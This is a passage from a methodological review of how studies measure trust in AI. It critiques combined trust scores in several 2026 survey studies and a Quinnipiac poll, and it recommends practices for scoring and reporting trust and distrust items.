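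They also found that trust did not significantly change the relation between AI quality and people's confidence in their research abilities. A null result for a combined score is even harder to interpret, because one dimension of trust could strengthen the relation while the other weakened it by the same amount.

Their main conclusion about trust is that it works as a threshold, below which better AI brings no relief from checking. The formula cannot show this because it is a straight line, in which each extra point of trust changes the relation by the same amount. The estimated benefits for wellbeing also rise in equal steps, from 0.04 at low trust to 0.09 at average trust and 0.14 at high trust. The low-trust estimate is not significant, but this does not show that the benefit is zero. Testing for a threshold would require comparing the straight line with a model that allows a sudden change.

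### Innovative teaching and "critical" trust

Zhiwen, Lin and Shang (2026), in *The impact of teachers' innovative teaching behaviors*, surveyed 513 vocational students in Guangdong, China. Students who described their teachers as more innovative were more engaged in their studies. The researchers estimated that trust in AI mediated 23% of the total effect of innovative teaching on engagement (0.116 of 0.514). They measured trust with a version of the 12-item Jian scale and combined all the items into one score, although Scharowski and colleagues had found separate trust and distrust factors in the scale.

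They conclude that innovative teachers foster "calibrated, critical trust", meaning confidence in AI's usefulness combined with awareness of its limitations. But their score cannot distinguish critical trust from uncritical trust. Suppose good teaching made students 0.7 points more confident on the seven trust items and also 0.7 points more suspicious on the five distrust items. With the distrust items reversed, the average would rise by only

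(7 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.7) ÷ 12 = 0.12.

The combination the researchers recommend would therefore barely change their measure of trust, but the measure would rise by the full 0.7 if students became more confident and less suspicious.

The description of the measure also doesn't mention reversing the distrust items. If nobody reversed them, suspicious students would have counted as trusting. The reported reliability of 0.81 doesn't show whether they were reversed. If items correlated at 0.5 within the trust and distrust sets and not at all between them, reliability would be 0.79 with or without reversal.

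The figures that support a single factor are unreliable too. For the trust scale, the article reports a chi-square of 3.01 times its degrees of freedom and an RMSEA of 0.031. With 513 people, the usual formula gives

√((3.01 − 1) ÷ 513) = 0.063.

A one-factor model of the 12-item trust scale should have 54 degrees of freedom, but the table lists 101 for that scale and 54 for the 16-item engagement scale, so the two entries may be swapped.

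If the scoring was correct, Zhiwen and colleagues can still claim that students with more innovative teachers viewed AI more favourably overall, and that this view was associated with greater engagement. A reanalysis should enter trust and distrust as separate variables. If innovative teaching was associated with higher trust but not with lower distrust, this would be some support for critical trust, though not for calibration, which a questionnaire alone cannot show.

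### Trust at the start of a chain

*Epistemic Trust in Generative AI and the Reshaping of Professional Judgment* reports on 420 university teachers of English in China. Its model begins with epistemic trust as one variable. Teachers with more trust reported that AI had reshaped their professional judgement more (0.476), which went with more moral stress (0.490), which in turn went with less professional development (−0.405). Multiplying the three gives the effect along the whole chain:

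0.476 × 0.490 × (−0.405) = −0.094.

The article reports a coefficient of −0.095 for the indirect path and concludes that trust undermines professional development when it works through reshaped judgement. However, trust also had a direct positive relation with professional development, of 0.346. The two paths sum to about 0.25, so on balance more trusting teachers still reported more development. If the variables in the chain are in the correct order, the results support the claim that a path through stress offsets part of a positive relation.

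The two paths could also come from different parts of trust. Teachers who consider AI competent might use it to learn new methods, while those who believe its answers without question might feel uneasy about how much it has changed their judgement. A reanalysis with separate scores for opinion of the AI and belief in its answers could show whether the same teachers experience both the benefit and the stress. If they do, the single variable was adequate for this purpose.

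A similar problem arises in *Perceived AI empowerment and threat*, a study of 360 Chinese university students by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026). They argue that students can feel empowered and threatened by AI at the same time, and they measure the two feelings separately. But in their model, both feelings affect dependence on AI through one trust variable, which empowerment raises and threat lowers. If threat mainly creates suspicion and empowerment mainly creates confidence, a single variable would miss the difference.

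Trust is a moderator in one of these four studies, a mediator in two and a starting point in the other. Ramli and colleagues found a similar variety of roles in 11 studies of students. Some of this variety reflects different research questions, but studies also measure "trust" with different mixtures of items, so the trust coefficients from two studies may not describe the same attitude.

### One question for a whole country

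Opinion polls often have room for only one question about trust. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how often, in their view, they "can trust the information generated by AI". The poll covered 1,397 adults, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Quinnipiac University (2025) had asked the same question a year earlier:

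| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all of the time | 4% | 3% |
| Most of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Hardly ever | 24% | 27% |

This question is closer to epistemic trust than many longer scales are, because it is about information rather than friendliness or the law. Repeating the same wording also lets researchers track changes. Quinnipiac University reports that, over the same year, the share of Americans who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, and the share using them to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Use increased while trust hardly changed, which a score combining the two would have hidden.

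The answers are less informative about individuals. Someone who trusts AI "only some of the time" may believe it about recipes and never about medicine, or may half-believe all of its output. That level of trust may also be well calibrated, if the system the person uses is often wrong. The question does not specify a system, so respondents could be thinking of a chatbot, a search summary or AI-written posts on social media.

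Random error is a bigger problem for correlations than for percentages. In a sample of this size, random errors in individual answers largely average out, and each percentage is accurate to within about three points before allowing for the poll's weighting. But if half of the variation in answers to a single question were random error, a true correlation of 0.6 with a behavior such as checking AI answers would shrink to 0.6 × √0.5 = 0.42. Researchers also can't estimate this error from one question unless the same people answer it again.

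### Rules for choosing, scoring and reporting

The right number of scores depends on what the researcher wants to find out:

| Purpose | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Following a population's trust over several years | One question, always with the same wording |
| Finding out whether people believe an AI's answers | Several items about belief, averaged by themselves |
| Adjusting for general attitudes to AI in a study of something else | A total, if most of its variation comes from a general factor |
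| Explaining why people check, accept or learn from AI output | Separate scores |
| Describing one person's strengths and weaknesses of trust | Separate scores, if the differences between them are reliable |

Researchers should choose between a total score and separate scores before seeing how the scores relate to the outcome. Otherwise, they can try a total and four subscales and report whichever gives a significant result. If they plan to use a total, they should still calculate the separate scores and check whether each relates to the outcome in roughly the same way. If some subscales relate positively to the outcome and others negatively, the total should not be the main result, even if it is highly reliable.

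Researchers can reverse caution or distrust scores and add them to trust when evidence from balanced items supports a single dimension. Negative wording alone is not enough reason to do so. When a total makes sense, it is usually better to average the items within each dimension first and then average the dimensions. Otherwise the dimension with the most items gets the most weight, as trust does on the Jian scale.

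A report should list the items or say where to find them, and state the response range, which items are reverse-scored and how much weight each dimension has. It should also give the reliability of every score used and the correlations between dimensions. *The persuasive power of large language models* does some of this well. It reports separate reliabilities for human-like trust (0.94) and functionality trust (0.95). It also discloses that the researchers linked two similarly worded items after seeing the data, and reports the resulting fit (RMSEA = 0.076).

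The name of a score should match its items. If a total combines accuracy, privacy, friendliness and ease of use, "overall attitude to the AI" is a more accurate name than "epistemic trust". Researchers who have already published a total can often correct the problem easily by releasing the answers to each item, which lets others calculate the separate scores without repeating the survey.
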